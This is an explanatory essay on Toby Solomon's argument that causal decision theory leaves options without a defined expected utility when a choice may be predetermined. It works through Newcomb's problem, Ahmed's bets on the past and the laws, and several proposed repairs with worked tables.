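# Toby Solomon on causal decision theory and predetermined choices

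## Causal decision theory and Ahmed's bet on the past

Causal decision theory (CDT) is the view that an option should be judged by what it would bring about. The philosopher Toby Solomon described a difficulty for it, the predetermination problem, in the journal *Synthese* (online 2019, print 2021). His staff page at LMU Munich lists a 2021 doctorate on the same subject from the Australian National University. Solomon argues that CDT gives an option no defined value if the agent has any credence that the past has already settled the choice. Three changes to the theory would restore a value, but he argues that each has a serious drawback. He presents this as a challenge for causal decision theorists to meet, not as a refutation.

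### Expected utility and Newcomb's problem

Decision theorists usually rank options by expected utility. They list the states, which are the ways the world might be that affect the result but that the agent cannot influence. For each option, they average how good its outcome would be across the states, weighting each state by a probability.

Evidential decision theory (EDT) and CDT disagree about which probability to use when weighting states. EDT treats an option as being as good as the news that one had chosen it, so it weights each state by its probability given that choice. CDT uses a causal probability, which equals the agent's unconditional credence in the state whenever the option has no influence on it. The two probabilities usually agree, but they differ when an option is evidence of something it does not cause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* illustrates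 the difference with a coin of unknown bias. If the first toss lands heads, that is evidence that the next will too, but the first toss has no effect on the second.

The standard test case is Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969. A clear box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take the opaque box alone or take both. Yesterday a reliable predictor put the million in the opaque box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and left the box empty if it predicted that the agent would take both.

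| | Million in the opaque box | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Opaque box alone | $1,000,000 | nothing |
| Both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Suppose the agent is 99% confident that the prediction is right, whichever option she takes. In *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, Kment calculates each option's expected value under EDT, using dollars as the measure of utility. Taking one box has an expected value of 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. Taking both has an expected value of 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000. EDT therefore favours taking one box.

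CDT favours two. David Lewis gave one of its best-known formulations in *Causal decision theory* (1981), and Sandgren and Williamson (2020), in *Determinism, Counterfactuals, and Decision*, write it in this form:

U(A) = Σ C(K) · u(o(A, K)), summed over every K

Here A is an option and U(A) is its score; the agent should take an option with the highest score. Each K is a "dependency hypothesis", a complete account of how the things she cares about depend on what she does, including the outcome each option would bring about. C(K) is her credence in K, o(A, K) is the outcome A would bring about if K were true, and u is the utility of that outcome. The agent gives K the same weight, C(K), whichever option she is scoring, even if choosing A would be excellent evidence for or against K.

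Newcomb's problem needs only two such hypotheses, one in which the million is in place and one in which it isn't. If the agent's credence in the first is c, taking one box scores 1,000,000c and taking both boxes scores 1,000,000c + 1,000. Taking both therefore scores $1,000 more, whatever the value of c.

The value of c drops out, which is the point of the dominance argument. The million is either there or not, nothing she does now can change that, and in either case she gets $1,000 more by taking both boxes. Elga (2021), in *Confession of a causal decision theorist*, spells out what the argument requires. The agent must be certain that she has no influence over whether the million is there. Among the worlds where it is there, she must prefer every one in which she takes two boxes to every one in which she takes one, and likewise among the worlds where it is missing.

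Most people who take both boxes leave with $1,000, while most who take only one leave with $1 million. Causalists know this, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they usually answer that the problem is unusual and rewards irrationality. Some still defend taking both boxes even when the prediction is certain to be accurate.

### Determinism and the single choice

Determinism is the thesis that the complete state of the world at one time, together with the laws of nature, fixes everything that happens at every other time. A particular choice is predetermined if the past and the laws already settle it, whether or not they settle everything else. Most writers on the subject discuss determinism. Solomon thinks this is a mistake, and that seems right. If the past and the laws already settle whether someone raises her hand in the next minute, the random decay of an atom in another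 galaxy doesn't help her. She also doesn't have to believe in determinism to be in difficulty, since some credence that this one choice is predetermined is enough.

Arif Ahmed's example, which Solomon adopts and generalises, uses the stronger assumption because it makes the case cleaner. Ahmed's preprint *Causal Decision Theory is false* was published in 2014 as *Causal Decision Theory and the Fixity of the Past*. The agent in the example, Suzie, is a "soft determinist". She believes that the past and the laws determine everything she does, but that she still acts freely. Ahmed uses "freely" in a weak sense that requires only that CDT ought to be able to guide her choice.

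### Betting on the Past

Suzie must either raise her hand, which commits her to Bet 1, or lower it, which commits her to Bet 2. Both are bets on the same proposition:

P: the state of the world in the distant past, together with the actual laws of nature, determines that Suzie now lowers her hand.

Ahmed picks Christmas Day, 10 million BC, as the time in question. Suzie takes Bet 2 by lowering her hand, so P amounts to the claim that the past and the laws determine that she takes Bet 2.

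| | P | Not P |
|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 (raise hand) | wins $10 | loses $1 |
| Bet 2 (lower hand) | wins $1 | loses $10 |

Ahmed uses "the actual laws" as a fixed label for the laws our world has, even when he considers what would have happened in other circumstances. On this reading, P is a claim about the state of the world on one day long ago. Suppose that, under the actual laws, an electron's being in a certain state on that day leads to Suzie's lowering her hand now. Then P is true in any possible world where the electron was in that state on that day, even one in which Suzie never exists.

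Nothing she does now affects the distant past, so she can't influence whether P is true. Let p be her credence in P. For both bets, CDT therefore weights the first column by p and the second by 1 − p.

Bet 1: 10p − (1 − p) = 11p − 1

Bet 2: p − 10(1 − p) = 11p − 10

Bet 1 comes out $9 ahead whatever p is. The same result follows by dominance, since Bet 1 pays more in each column.

Ahmed supports the step about equal weights with Lewis's account of "what would happen if". On this account, what would happen if Suzie raised her hand is what happens in the nearest possible worlds where she raises it. These worlds match actual history until shortly before she acts. If she does not actually raise her hand, they then diverge from it through a "small miracle", a minor violation of the actual laws, perhaps one extra neuron firing. The nearest worlds where she lowers her hand share the same distant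 past, so P is true in both sets of worlds or false in both. If Suzie follows this reasoning, she must be equally confident that P would hold if she raised her hand and that P would hold if she lowered it.

She can work out the result of each bet before she moves. If she raises her hand, then the past and the laws did not determine that she would lower it, so P is false and she loses $1 on Bet 1. If she lowers it, she is certain that the past and the laws determined this, because she is certain of determinism, so P is true and she wins $1 on Bet 2. Yet if p is 0.9, CDT values Bet 1 at $8.90 and Bet 2 at −$0.10, even though she is sure that she would lose a dollar by taking the first and win a dollar by taking the second. Ahmed adds that a bookmaker could repeat the offer and take a dollar each time from anyone who followed CDT's advice.

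EDT correctly recommends Bet 2. The probability of P is 0 given that she takes Bet 1 and 1 given that she takes Bet 2, so Bet 1 scores −$1 and Bet 2 scores $1.

### A bet against the laws of nature

Ahmed also restates the intuition against Bet 1 more vividly, though he is careful not to offer this as an independent argument. Let N be the proposition that the actual laws have always held and will hold for the next five minutes. Bet 1 is scored at the nearest worlds in which Suzie raises her hand. If she does raise it, the nearest such world is the actual one, where N is true and she loses $1. If she in fact lowers it, then P is true, and the nearest worlds in which she raises it contain a miracle. In those worlds she wins $10, but N is false. With Bet 2, she wins $1 where N is true and loses $10 where N is false.

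| | The laws hold (N) | The laws fail |
|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 (raise hand) | loses $1 | wins $10 |
| Bet 2 (lower hand) | wins $1 | loses $10 |

Bet 1 now looks like a $1 bet, at ten to one, that the laws of nature will break down within five minutes, which Suzie is certain will not happen.

A causalist could object that these columns are not proper states, because on Lewis's account whether the laws would hold depends on which way Suzie moves her hand. That is right, so dominance reasoning does not apply to the second table. But it is a weak defence, because the weight on the $10 win is still p. A large part of Bet 1's score therefore comes from an outcome that requires broken laws, and Suzie's credence that the laws will be broken is zero.

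Wolfgang Schwarz's blog post *Decision-making under determinism* traces the trouble to a clash between two things that a causalist would like to say. The past is outside our control, and so are the laws, so both should stay fixed while we compare options. But in a deterministic world the two together entail what we do, and nobody can hold both fixed and still vary the choice. Something has to give, and on Lewis's account of counterfactuals it is the laws. (Ahmed has a companion case, Betting on the Laws, that exploits this directly.)

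### How much the case adds to Newcomb's problem

Opponents of CDT had long complained that two-boxers end up poorer, and Ahmed may only have restated the complaint. His case certainly has the same structure as Newcomb's problem. Sandgren and Williamson, who discuss the case with a $2 prize for Bet 2 instead of $1, derive CDT's preference for Bet 1 from the same dominance principle that supports taking two boxes.

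Ahmed replies that people react to the two cases differently. Many thoughtful people take two boxes even against an unerring predictor, but everyone he showed the bets to, "in philosophy seminars and in pubs", preferred Bet 2, including the causalists, who insisted that CDT must somehow agree with them. He adds that one can dismiss a supernatural predictor as fantasy, but plenty of sensible people are soft determinists.

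The poll was informal, and not everyone agrees. Schwarz, in *Fixing the Past and the Laws (EDC, ch.5)*, suspects that people's judgments depend largely on how the bet is worded. On a natural reading, Suzie can make "the past and the actual laws determine that you lower your hand" false by raising her hand, and CDT then recommends Bet 2 as well. The method of payment is another distraction. If the bookmaker finds out whether P is true by watching her hand, the money depends on her hand and not on the past, so everyone should again agree on Bet 2.

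Schwarz therefore removes the bookmaker from the case. Suppose you strongly want the past to have been one that leads, under a particular set of laws, to your lowering your hand, but you also mildly enjoy raising it. To Schwarz this looks just like Newcomb's problem, and raising the hand looks like the better choice, though Schwarz says the intuition is not strong. Elga constructs a similar case, "Newcomb on the past", whose payoffs exactly match those of the two boxes, and finds that anyone sympathetic to causal dominance is under pressure to apply it there too. I think this weakens Ahmed's claim that CDT's advice is plainly wrong, though it doesn't affect the claim about what that advice is.

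Another possible reply is that CDT does not apply to agents whose choices are predetermined. Ahmed answers with a variant in which the laws are chancy and make it only 80% likely that Bet 1 loses and Bet 2 wins. With suitably adjusted stakes, CDT still recommends the worse bet. Ahmed also argues that the purpose of a decision theory is to advise people like us, whether or not our choices are determined.

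### The two cells that cannot come true

The objection that bears most directly on Solomon's problem concerns the table. Each cell stands for an act-state pair, which combines one option with one state. Suzie is certain that two of these pairs will never occur. She will not raise her hand while the past and the actual laws determine that she lowers it, so nobody will collect the $10. Given determinism, she also will not lower her hand unless the past and the laws determine that she does, so nobody will lose $10. Without those two cells, the choice is between a certain loss of $1 and a certain gain of $1. CDT then recommends Bet 2, and Ahmed's case is no longer a counterexample to it.

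Ahmed replies that a causalist may not cross out these two cells. Before she decides, Suzie has some credence that P is true. Since her act has no influence on P, she must have the same credence that P would still be true if she raised her hand. CDT weights the $10 cell by exactly that credence, so the weight is above zero. The same reasoning applies to the $10 loss. For a causalist, the possibilities open to a free agent include what would happen if she acted differently, even when she is certain that it won't happen. Ahmed thinks that a causalist who drops the two cells has given up CDT.

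The reply looks sound about the weights for CDT in its standard forms, because the equal weights that rule out deleting the cells also justify taking two boxes. But CDT has to multiply each weight by a utility. Ahmed takes the $10 in the table for granted, while Solomon doubts that a cell has a utility at all when its act and state contradict each other.

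## Solomon's argument that expected utility becomes undefined

CDT scores an option by adding up weighted utilities, so a single cell without a utility can leave the option without a score. Solomon argues in five steps that this happens.

1. A rational agent may give some credence to her present choice being predetermined.
2. Some act-state pairs in her decision are then inconsistent. In Newcomb's problem, for instance, one state is that the past and the laws settle that she takes both boxes, and one of her options is to take only one.
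3. An inconsistent pair describes an impossible outcome, and an impossible outcome has no sensible utility.
4. Her choice has no influence on the past. By the reasoning that supports two-boxing, the causal probability of each state is therefore her plain credence in it, whichever option she is judging. The inconsistent pairs get a weight above zero.
5. A sum with an undefined term that carries positive weight is itself undefined, so CDT gives the option no expected utility.

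An option's expected utility becomes undefined if the agent has any credence above zero that the past has determined she will choose otherwise. Suppose she thinks there is one chance in a million that the past has determined she will take both boxes. The expected utility of taking one box is then a sum that includes one millionth of an undefined value, so the sum is undefined too.

An agent who is certain that her choice is not predetermined avoids the problem. But CDT is supposed to advise every rational agent, so the causalist would have to show that any doubt about this is irrational. Solomon thinks that no human could have evidence that rules out predetermination.

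The third step relies on the idea that utilities measure how good it would be for the world to turn out a certain way, and taking one box while determined to take both isn't a way for the world to turn out. A paraconsistent logic, which tolerates some contradictions, might make sense of such an outcome, but Solomon expects few people to give up classical logic to rescue a decision theory. In *Decision*, an earlier conference talk, Solomon (2018) also assumes a "necessitarian" account of the laws of nature, on which laws make things happen rather than just summarising what happens.

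A causalist will want to resist the fourth step by giving the inconsistent pairs a weight of zero. In the talk, Solomon replies, much as Ahmed does about the two impossible cells, that a causalist who drops the link between lack of influence and unconditional probability has dropped CDT. Even if the past influences the choice, the weights depend only on whether the choice influences the past.

### Newcomb's problem with six states

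The usual table for Newcomb's problem has two states, one for each prediction. Solomon divides each state by whether the agent's choice is predetermined and, if so, to which option. In the illustrative credences below, the predictor is right nine times out of ten when the choice is predetermined.

| State | Credence | Opaque box alone | Both boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| S1: predetermined to one-box, predicted to one-box | 0.36 | $1,000,000 | undefined |
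| S2: predetermined to one-box, predicted to two-box | 0.04 | nothing | undefined |
| S3: predetermined to two-box, predicted to one-box | 0.04 | undefined | $1,001,000 |
| S4: predetermined to two-box, predicted to two-box | 0.36 | undefined | $1,000 |
| S5: not predetermined, predicted to one-box | 0.10 | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| S6: not predetermined, predicted to two-box | 0.10 | nothing | $1,000 |

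For taking the opaque box alone, the undefined cells are S3 and S4, with a combined weight of 0.04 + 0.36 = 0.40. For taking both boxes they are S1 and S2, and the combined weight is again 0.40. So 40% of the weight for each option falls on cells with no utility. The rest can be added up:

Opaque box alone: 0.36 × 1,000,000 + 0.10 × 1,000,000 = 460,000, plus two undefined terms

Both boxes: 0.04 × 1,001,000 + 0.36 × 1,000 + 0.10 × 1,001,000 + 0.10 × 1,000 = 140,600, plus two undefined terms

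It would be a mistake to compare 460,000 with 140,600 and take one box, because skipping an undefined cell has the same effect on the sum as giving it a utility of zero, which in this table is the utility of leaving with nothing. Utility scales also have no natural zero, so if the undefined cells had more weight under one option than the other, skipping them could make the ranking depend on where zero was set.

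Dominance reasoning also fails. Taking both boxes pays $1,000 more in S5 and S6, but the two options can't be compared in the other four rows. Dominance, the causalist's favourite argument, requires a full table, and the agent's doubts about predetermination leave the table incomplete.

### Ahmed's bet with a third column

Ahmed's Suzie believes in soft determinism, and the table in *Causal Decision Theory is false* has only two columns, one for P, the proposition that the past and the laws determine that she takes Bet 2, and one for not P. Solomon makes the case more general by adding the possibility that her choice is not predetermined at all, so P can now be false in two ways. The credences are again illustrative.

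| | Determined to take Bet 2 (P), 0.48 | Determined to take Bet 1 (not P), 0.48 | Not determined (not P), 0.04 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | | −$1 | −$1 |
| Bet 2 | $1 | | −$10 |

The defined part of Bet 1 is −0.48 − 0.04 = −$0.52, and the defined part of Bet 2 is 0.48 − 0.40 = $0.08. Each bet also has an undefined value with a weight of 0.48.

Ahmed puts $10 in the first blank and −$10 in the second. Bet 1 then has an expected utility of $4.28 and Bet 2 has one of −$4.72, so Bet 1 has its familiar $9 lead. Without those two values, Bet 2 is 60 cents ahead. With these credences, CDT's notorious advice to take Bet 1 therefore depends on the utilities of two outcomes that the agent knows will not occur.

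Ahmed uses the case to argue that CDT gives bad advice. In the talk, Solomon disclaims any interest in intuitions about which bet is right and objects that CDT gives no advice at all. This makes Solomon's argument harder to dismiss for someone who, like Schwarz, doesn't share the intuition in favour of Bet 2.

### Ways to keep the blanks out

Solomon argues that going back from the six-state table to the two-state one doesn't solve the problem, even though the money depends only on what is in the opaque box and none of the two-state table's cells is contradictory. The reason is partition invariance, the principle that an option's expected utility should not depend on how finely one divides up the states. If the principle holds and expected utility is undefined in the six-state table, it is undefined in the two-state table too. The two-state cell for taking one box with the million in place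 includes the case in which the agent was determined to take both, so its value isn't simply $1,000,000.

A causalist could reject this assumption. Lewis's dependency hypotheses need to cover only what the agent cares about, and if she cares only about money, she seems to have no reason to distinguish S1 from S5. In the talk, Solomon says that the problem arises when the agent's choice might already be determined and whether it is determined bears on something she cares about. In the paper's abstract, he drops the second condition and says that expected utilities are undefined whenever predetermination is a possibility. The abstract's wider claim needs partition invariance, but the talk's narrower claim doesn't, because the payoffs in Ahmed's bet depend on predetermination itself. Even if we merge the last two columns, Bet 1 still has its blank under P.

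A causalist might reply that a rational agent would never care whether her choice was predetermined. CDT's silence would then be as harmless as its lack of advice for someone who bets on a contradiction and thinks she might win. One might argue for this by saying that we can rationally value only what we can experience, and that a predetermined choice and an open one are compatible with exactly the same experiences. In the talk, Solomon replies that this would rule out too much, since people write wills, care about climate change, want their scientific theories to be true and worry about whether anyone is morally responsible. A weaker proposal, that we can value only what makes a difference to the properties of points in space and time, still has trouble with the last two. In Ahmed's bet, the problem also arises even if the agent cares only about the money.

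Another suggestion is to forbid any state that contains information about what the agent will do. Solomon accepts that this rule would be sensible if no choice were predetermined, since leaving the information out would simplify the table and change nothing. But the rule doesn't work for predetermined choices, because a complete description of the world ten million years ago, together with the laws, can entail that Suzie lowers her hand without mentioning her or her hand. To keep such states out, the rule would have to exclude every past that settles the choice, which is already one of the repairs Solomon discusses.

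Solomon argues that the problem arises only when the choice is predetermined. One might object that the state "I will take both boxes, and the predictor has foreseen it" is inconsistent with taking one box even if nothing in the past settles the matter. Solomon replies that the state then has zero weight. If nothing outside the agent's control entails that she will take both boxes, then taking one box causes her not to be in a world where she takes both. The causal probability of her taking both, if she takes one, is therefore zero, and the undefined utility drops out of the calculation. The weight stays positive only when something she cannot influence, such as the past and the laws, entails the choice. This reply seems right, and it also explains why ordinary predictions about oneself don't cause problems for CDT.

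The last group of replies to the argument changes what the options are. One could insist that a predetermined movement isn't an act, so that no act is ever inconsistent with a state. Solomon objects that "act" is a technical term here, and that we shouldn't settle a dispute by defining the term to suit one side.

Hedden (2012) makes a more serious proposal in *Consistency in Choice and Credence*, a doctoral thesis at MIT. Hedden imagines a hiker, Jane, who reaches a fast-flowing creek. She is able to ford it but seriously doubts that she can. It would be odd to call her irrational for turning back. Hedden concludes that a person's options are the decisions she can make at that moment, not actions such as fording creeks. Unlike fording a creek, deciding is not generally something a person can try to do and fail.

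Solomon has some sympathy with this but points out that the past could just as well have determined which decision she makes. The table would then list "decide to take one box" instead of "take one box", and the same cells would be blank.

Hedden does consider agents who cannot make a certain decision. Suppose a demon is watching your brain and will strike you down if you are about to make the decision that looks best to you. Hedden thinks there is then nothing you rationally ought to do, because the demands of rationality apply only to agents free of such interference. Solomon takes Hedden to think the same of an agent whose decision is predetermined. But this gives no guidance to an agent who is unsure whether her decision is predetermined, and in Solomon's problem she is always unsure. Saying that she should decide as though it weren't would be a further commitment, which doesn't follow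 from treating options as decisions.

Hedden's account requires that an agent be able to carry out each of her options, and that her options depend only on her mental state. *Options must be external* (2020) argues that these requirements together imply that nobody ever has any options, because a demon of this kind is always possible. The paper proposes dropping the second requirement. An agent's options would then depend partly on facts outside her mind, so she could be unsure what they are and would still need advice for deciding under that uncertainty.

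### Earlier and later versions of the thought

The philosopher Alexander Pruss had made a closely related point in a 2010 blog post. He imagines Fred, who cares only about your interests and knows everything except what you will choose and what your choice will cause. Ideally, you would make the choice that Fred would be most pleased to hear about. But if determinism is true, what Fred knows is incompatible with all but one of your options. To value any of the others, Fred would have to calculate an expectation conditional on something impossible, and no such expectation exists. Pruss adds that even an agent who only takes determinism seriously as a possibility faces a difficulty.

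The post therefore anticipates a good part of Solomon's argument, though it concerns determinism in general rather than a single choice. Its conclusion is also far bolder. Pruss infers that CDT requires agents who disbelieve in determinism, adds the premise that we can choose rationally without being wrong about the basic structure of reality, and concludes that determinism is false. Someone who accepts the argument that the formula has a gap can more easily conclude that the formula needs repair, as Solomon does.

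Kment later found the same gap through a different argument. Kment defines the "real value" of an option as the value of the outcome in those possible worlds where the agent takes it and everything her decision doesn't affect is as it actually is. If the past and the laws rule the option out, there are no such worlds and it has no real value. Its expected real value is therefore undefined unless she is certain that the option is compatible with everything her decision doesn't affect. Kment takes this as a reason to extend the theory to cover cases where an option has no real value.

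A causalist can make expected utility defined again by changing one of three inputs to the formula: the utilities of the inconsistent cells, the causal probabilities that weight them, or the set of states the agent considers.

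## Repairs that change the utilities or the causal probabilities

The subjunctive-utility repair supplies the missing utilities, and the revised-probability repair removes probability from the cells that lack them. Solomon stays neutral on whether these repairs change CDT or only spell out what causalists were already committed to. Changing the utilities preserves two-boxing but gives the wrong answer on Ahmed's bet. CDT can get Ahmed's bet right if the probabilities are changed instead, but it then no longer guarantees two-boxing.

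### Filling the blanks with what would have happened

The subjunctive-utility repair (SubU in Solomon's paper) gives a blank cell the value of what would happen if the agent did otherwise. Solomon thinks Lewis's 1981 theory, on its most obvious reading, already implies this. For example, in S4 the past and the laws determine that the agent takes both boxes, and the opaque box is empty. If she took only the opaque box, she would get nothing, so the blank cell for that act is worth $0. In S3 the opaque box contains $1,000,000, so the corresponding cell is worth $1,000,000.

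The world that fills the blank can be consistent. It contains a small miracle relative to S4's laws, but it obeys its own laws, as every possible world must.

Each prediction has a total credence of 0.50, so one-boxing now scores $500,000 and two-boxing scores $501,000. Two-boxing is better by $1,000 in every row, so the dominance argument works again.

In Ahmed's bet, the same method fills in the blanks as Ahmed did, so Bet 1 again leads by $9. The abstract of *Causal decision theory's predetermination problem* (2021) describes the drawback as allowing "epistemically impossible outcomes to contribute to expected utility", meaning outcomes that the agent knows will not occur.

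How serious this drawback is depends on how bad Bet 1 seems. Anyone who, like Schwarz, finds the case no worse than Newcomb's problem could adopt the repair with little difficulty. Sandgren and Williamson call people who would accept such bets "die-hard causalists", and concede that if the die-hards are right, standard CDT is already compatible with determinism. But they want the die-hards to explain how it could be sensible to take a bet that pays only if the laws are broken.

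### Moving the weight to other cells

The revised-probability repair (PPII in Solomon's paper) gives each inconsistent cell a causal probability of zero and shares its weight among the option's other cells. Solomon finds versions of this repair in the work of John Cantwell and Dorothy Edgington. Adopting it means rejecting the fourth step of Solomon's argument, which gives the inconsistent cells positive weight.

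The repair needs a rule for redistributing the lost weight, and the simplest is to divide it among the remaining states in proportion to the agent's credences in them. In Ahmed's bet, both remaining cells for Bet 1 pay −$1, so Bet 1 is worth −$1. Bet 2 is worth (0.48 × 1 − 0.04 × 10) / 0.52, or about $0.15. The agent therefore takes Bet 2, as Ahmed thinks she should.

The same rule recommends one-boxing in the six-state Newcomb problem:

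Opaque box alone: 460,000 / 0.60 = $766,667

Both boxes: 140,600 / 0.60 = $234,333

(Filling each blank with the option's own overall score has the same effect. For one-boxing, U = 460,000 + 0.40U, which also gives $766,667.)

This happens because the states inconsistent with one-boxing are mostly ones where the opaque box is empty. Excluding them raises the probability of the million from 50% to 77% when she evaluates one-boxing. When she evaluates two-boxing, the probability falls to 23%. Her choice has become evidence about the prediction, which causal probabilities were supposed to prevent.

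Solomon also considers a rule that avoids this by splitting the weight of each inconsistent cell equally between the two consistent states that have the same prediction.

| State | Credence | Weight for one box | Weight for both boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| S1: predetermined to one-box, predicted to one-box | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0 |
| S2: predetermined to one-box, predicted to two-box | 0.04 | 0.22 | 0 |
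| S3: predetermined to two-box, predicted to one-box | 0.04 | 0 | 0.22 |
| S4: predetermined to two-box, predicted to two-box | 0.36 | 0 | 0.38 |
| S5: not predetermined, predicted to one-box | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.28 |
| S6: not predetermined, predicted to two-box | 0.10 | 0.28 | 0.12 |

The million now has a weight of 0.50 under both options, so one-boxing scores $500,000 and two-boxing $501,000. This rule favours two-boxing no matter how confident the agent is that her choice is predetermined.

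This repair doesn't carry over to Ahmed's bet, though. All the weight on P belongs to a state that is inconsistent with Bet 1, so there is no other P state to receive it. Splitting the lost weight equally between the two remaining columns doesn't work either, because Bet 2 then has a value of −$2.08, which is lower than Bet 1's. A causalist would need different sharing rules for the two problems and a reason for the difference.

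Solomon's more general objection uses what Elga calls the "Bonus Newcomb Problem". In a reconstruction with illustrative figures, the agent also receives $2,000 if the past and the laws have settled that she takes one box. She can't influence the past, so she can't influence the bonus. According to causalists, the bonus therefore shouldn't affect her choice, and she should still take both boxes for the extra $1,000.

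Under the equal-split rule, S1 and S2 have a combined weight of 0.60 when she evaluates one-boxing and no weight when she evaluates two-boxing. The bonus adds 0.60 × $2,000 = $1,200 to one-boxing and nothing to two-boxing, so one-boxing has the higher value, $501,200 compared with $501,000.

A more sophisticated sharing rule won't help. Under this repair, S1 and S2 always get zero weight when we evaluate two-boxing, so if they get any weight when we evaluate one-boxing, a large enough bonus will give one-boxing the higher expected utility. The rule could avoid this only if their weight shrank as the bonus grew. Solomon replies that every rational agent would then have to treat better outcomes as less likely. The probability of a state would also depend on how much someone wants it, which isn't a feature of the state.

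So the revised-probability repair gives up unconditional two-boxing. Its supporters could say that our intuitions about Newcomb's problem assume an open choice. Solomon thinks they would struggle to explain why, since they also hold that we can reason perfectly well while taking predetermination seriously.

### Selective Causal Decision Theory

Sandgren and Williamson try to keep the verdicts that you should take Bet 2 in Ahmed's case and both boxes in Newcomb's. Their first example is Simone, who is certain of determinism and is offered a bet on a proposition H about the past. If she bets, she wins a car worth $10,000 if H is true and loses $10 if H is false. She is 99% confident of H, but she knows that H and the laws together determine that she doesn't bet.

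Under CDT, the expected value of betting is 0.99 × 10,000 − 0.01 × 10 = $9,899.90, but if she bets, she can only lose $10. Sandgren and Williamson accept that she would win the car if H were true and she bet. They argue that this gives her no reason to bet, because she is certain that winning would require different laws. Their theory, Selective Causal Decision Theory, has three steps.

1. Identify the act-state pairs not worth taking seriously. A pair certainly qualifies if the agent is sure that it would violate the actual laws.
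2. For each option A, let D_A be the claim that one of the states ruled out for A is true. Replace the agent's credence in each state K with C(K given not-D_A).
3. Calculate expected utility with these new credences: U(A) = Σ C(K given not-D_A) · u(o(A, K)), summed over every K. An option is permissible if at least one of its pairs is worth taking seriously and no option scores higher.

In Ahmed's bet, the theory excludes the two cells that Suzie is certain will not occur. With Sandgren and Williamson's $2 prize for Bet 2, Bet 1 scores C(not P given not P) × (−1) = −$1, and Bet 2 scores C(P given P) × 2 = $2. For Simone, betting scores −$10 and refusing scores zero.

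Ahmed argued that a causalist may not drop such cells. Sandgren and Williamson reply that counterfactual reasoning belongs in the expected utility calculation, and that a causalist may first use other reasoning to decide what goes into it. They also deny that this is really EDT, because an agent drops a cell based on what she believes the laws allow, not because her act would be evidence against the state.

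The formula in step 2 is the proportional sharing rule, which recommends one-boxing in the six-state table. Sandgren and Williamson still get two-boxing in ordinary Newcomb cases because they use only two states: the million is there, or it isn't. Neither state specifies what the agent is determined to do, so neither rules out an option. A determinist may know that one of the four cells would violate the laws, but as long as she doesn't know which, she keeps them all, and the theory agrees with CDT.

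The recommended choice therefore depends heavily on how finely one divides the states, and a tiny change to the case can force a finer division. Suppose the agent receives one extra cent if she was predetermined to one-box, which she can't influence. Lewis's dependency hypotheses must cover everything she cares about, so they must now include the cent. Two-boxing is inconsistent with S1 and S2, and without them its score falls to $234,333. One-boxing still scores about $500,000, because S3 can stay merged with S5, and S4 with S6, and both merged states are consistent with one-boxing. The extra cent therefore changes her choice from two-boxing to one-boxing.

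In *Causal Decision Theory, Two-Boxing, and Deliberation-Compatibilism*, Solomon (2022) replies to the proposal. He accepts that it avoids Ahmed's counterexamples and lets people deliberate while believing their choices are determined. But he raises several worries about whether it recommends two-boxing in every version of Newcomb's problem.

Sandgren and Williamson's own rules give some support to this doubt. If the agent is certain that the laws guarantee a correct prediction, step 1 removes both cells where the predictor is wrong. One-boxing then scores $1,000,000 and two-boxing $1,000.

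Sandgren and Williamson also leave open how sure an agent must be that a cell violates the laws before she drops it. In their version of Ahmed's bet, she is only 99% confident that P determines Bet 2 and that its falsity determines Bet 1. If dropping a cell requires certainty, she should take Bet 1. If high confidence is enough, she should take Bet 2, but then it is also in doubt whether she should two-box in some Newcomb cases. They say that if she is 98% confident that winning big by two-boxing would break the laws, it may be indeterminate whether she ought to two-box. They also consider letting the answer depend on what she knows. This open question matters a good deal for Solomon's problem, which concerns agents who are unsure whether their choice is predetermined.

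### Judging each option as if it were possible

Kment openly gives up unconditional two-boxing. Kment holds that an agent, when judging an option, should assume that it is compatible with all the facts her decision doesn't affect, including the past and the laws of nature. She conditions her credences on that assumption, then calculates the option's expected value as a causal decision theorist would.

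The result is a mixture of EDT and CDT. The agent scores the option by EDT on the assumption that the unaffected facts determine her choice, and by CDT on the assumption that they don't. She then averages the two scores, weighting each by her credence in its assumption given that the option is compatible with the unaffected facts.

In the six-state example those weights are 2/3 and 1/3:

Opaque box alone: 2/3 × 900,000 + 1/3 × 500,000 = $766,667

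Both boxes: 2/3 × 101,000 + 1/3 × 501,000 = $234,333

These are the figures that proportional sharing gave. An agent should take both boxes if she is certain that the unaffected facts don't determine her choice, and only one if she is certain that they do. If she is somewhere in between, the answer depends on the details of her credences.

An obvious objection is that the theory gives too much weight to the last step to certainty. Suppose the agent is 99% sure that the prediction is right and 50% sure that the million is there. If she is certain that the past and the laws give one option a chance of 0.9999 but don't determine her choice, one-boxing scores $500,000 and two-boxing $501,000. If she becomes certain that they do determine it, the scores jump to $990,000 and $11,000. Kment replies that this is unsurprising, because her credence in the million, given that an option is compatible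 with the unaffected facts, jumps as well. This explains the discontinuity, but I doubt it will satisfy anyone who found it implausible.

Kment also offers a case against Selective Causal Decision Theory. Yesterday someone tossed a coin with a 40% chance of heads. The agent is certain of determinism, and P is the proposition that the past and the laws determine that she doesn't raise her arm. Raising her arm is a bet that P is true or the coin landed heads. Not raising it is a bet that P is true and the coin landed tails. Either bet pays $1 if it wins and nothing if it loses.

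If she raises her arm, P is false, so she wins only if the coin landed heads. If she doesn't, P is true and she wins if it landed tails. Kment's theory therefore assigns $0.40 to raising her arm and $0.60 to not raising it. Standard CDT assigns them 0.6p + 0.4 and 0.6p, where p is her credence in P, so it recommends raising her arm. Kment argues that Selective Causal Decision Theory does too, because winning and losing are both lawfully possible whichever option she takes, so the theory excludes no outcome.

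Sandgren and Williamson could get the other answer by listing all four combinations of P and the coin as separate states. Their theory would then exclude the offending cells and give the same answer as Kment. But this would require a fine division of states here, although they need a coarse one in Newcomb's problem to protect two-boxing.

### Betting on the laws

In another of Ahmed's cases, Betting on the Laws, a scientist is almost certain that some deterministic laws L hold. She must either endorse or deny them, and cares only about being right. Endorsing them is clearly the better choice, but on Lewis's account of counterfactuals, CDT permits her to deny them.

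Suppose L is true and she endorses it. The nearest worlds where she denies it share her past, so they must contain a miracle. L is therefore false in those worlds, and her denial would have been right. A similar argument applies if she actually denies L. Whenever endorsing L would make her right, denying it would too, so CDT never ranks endorsing above denying.
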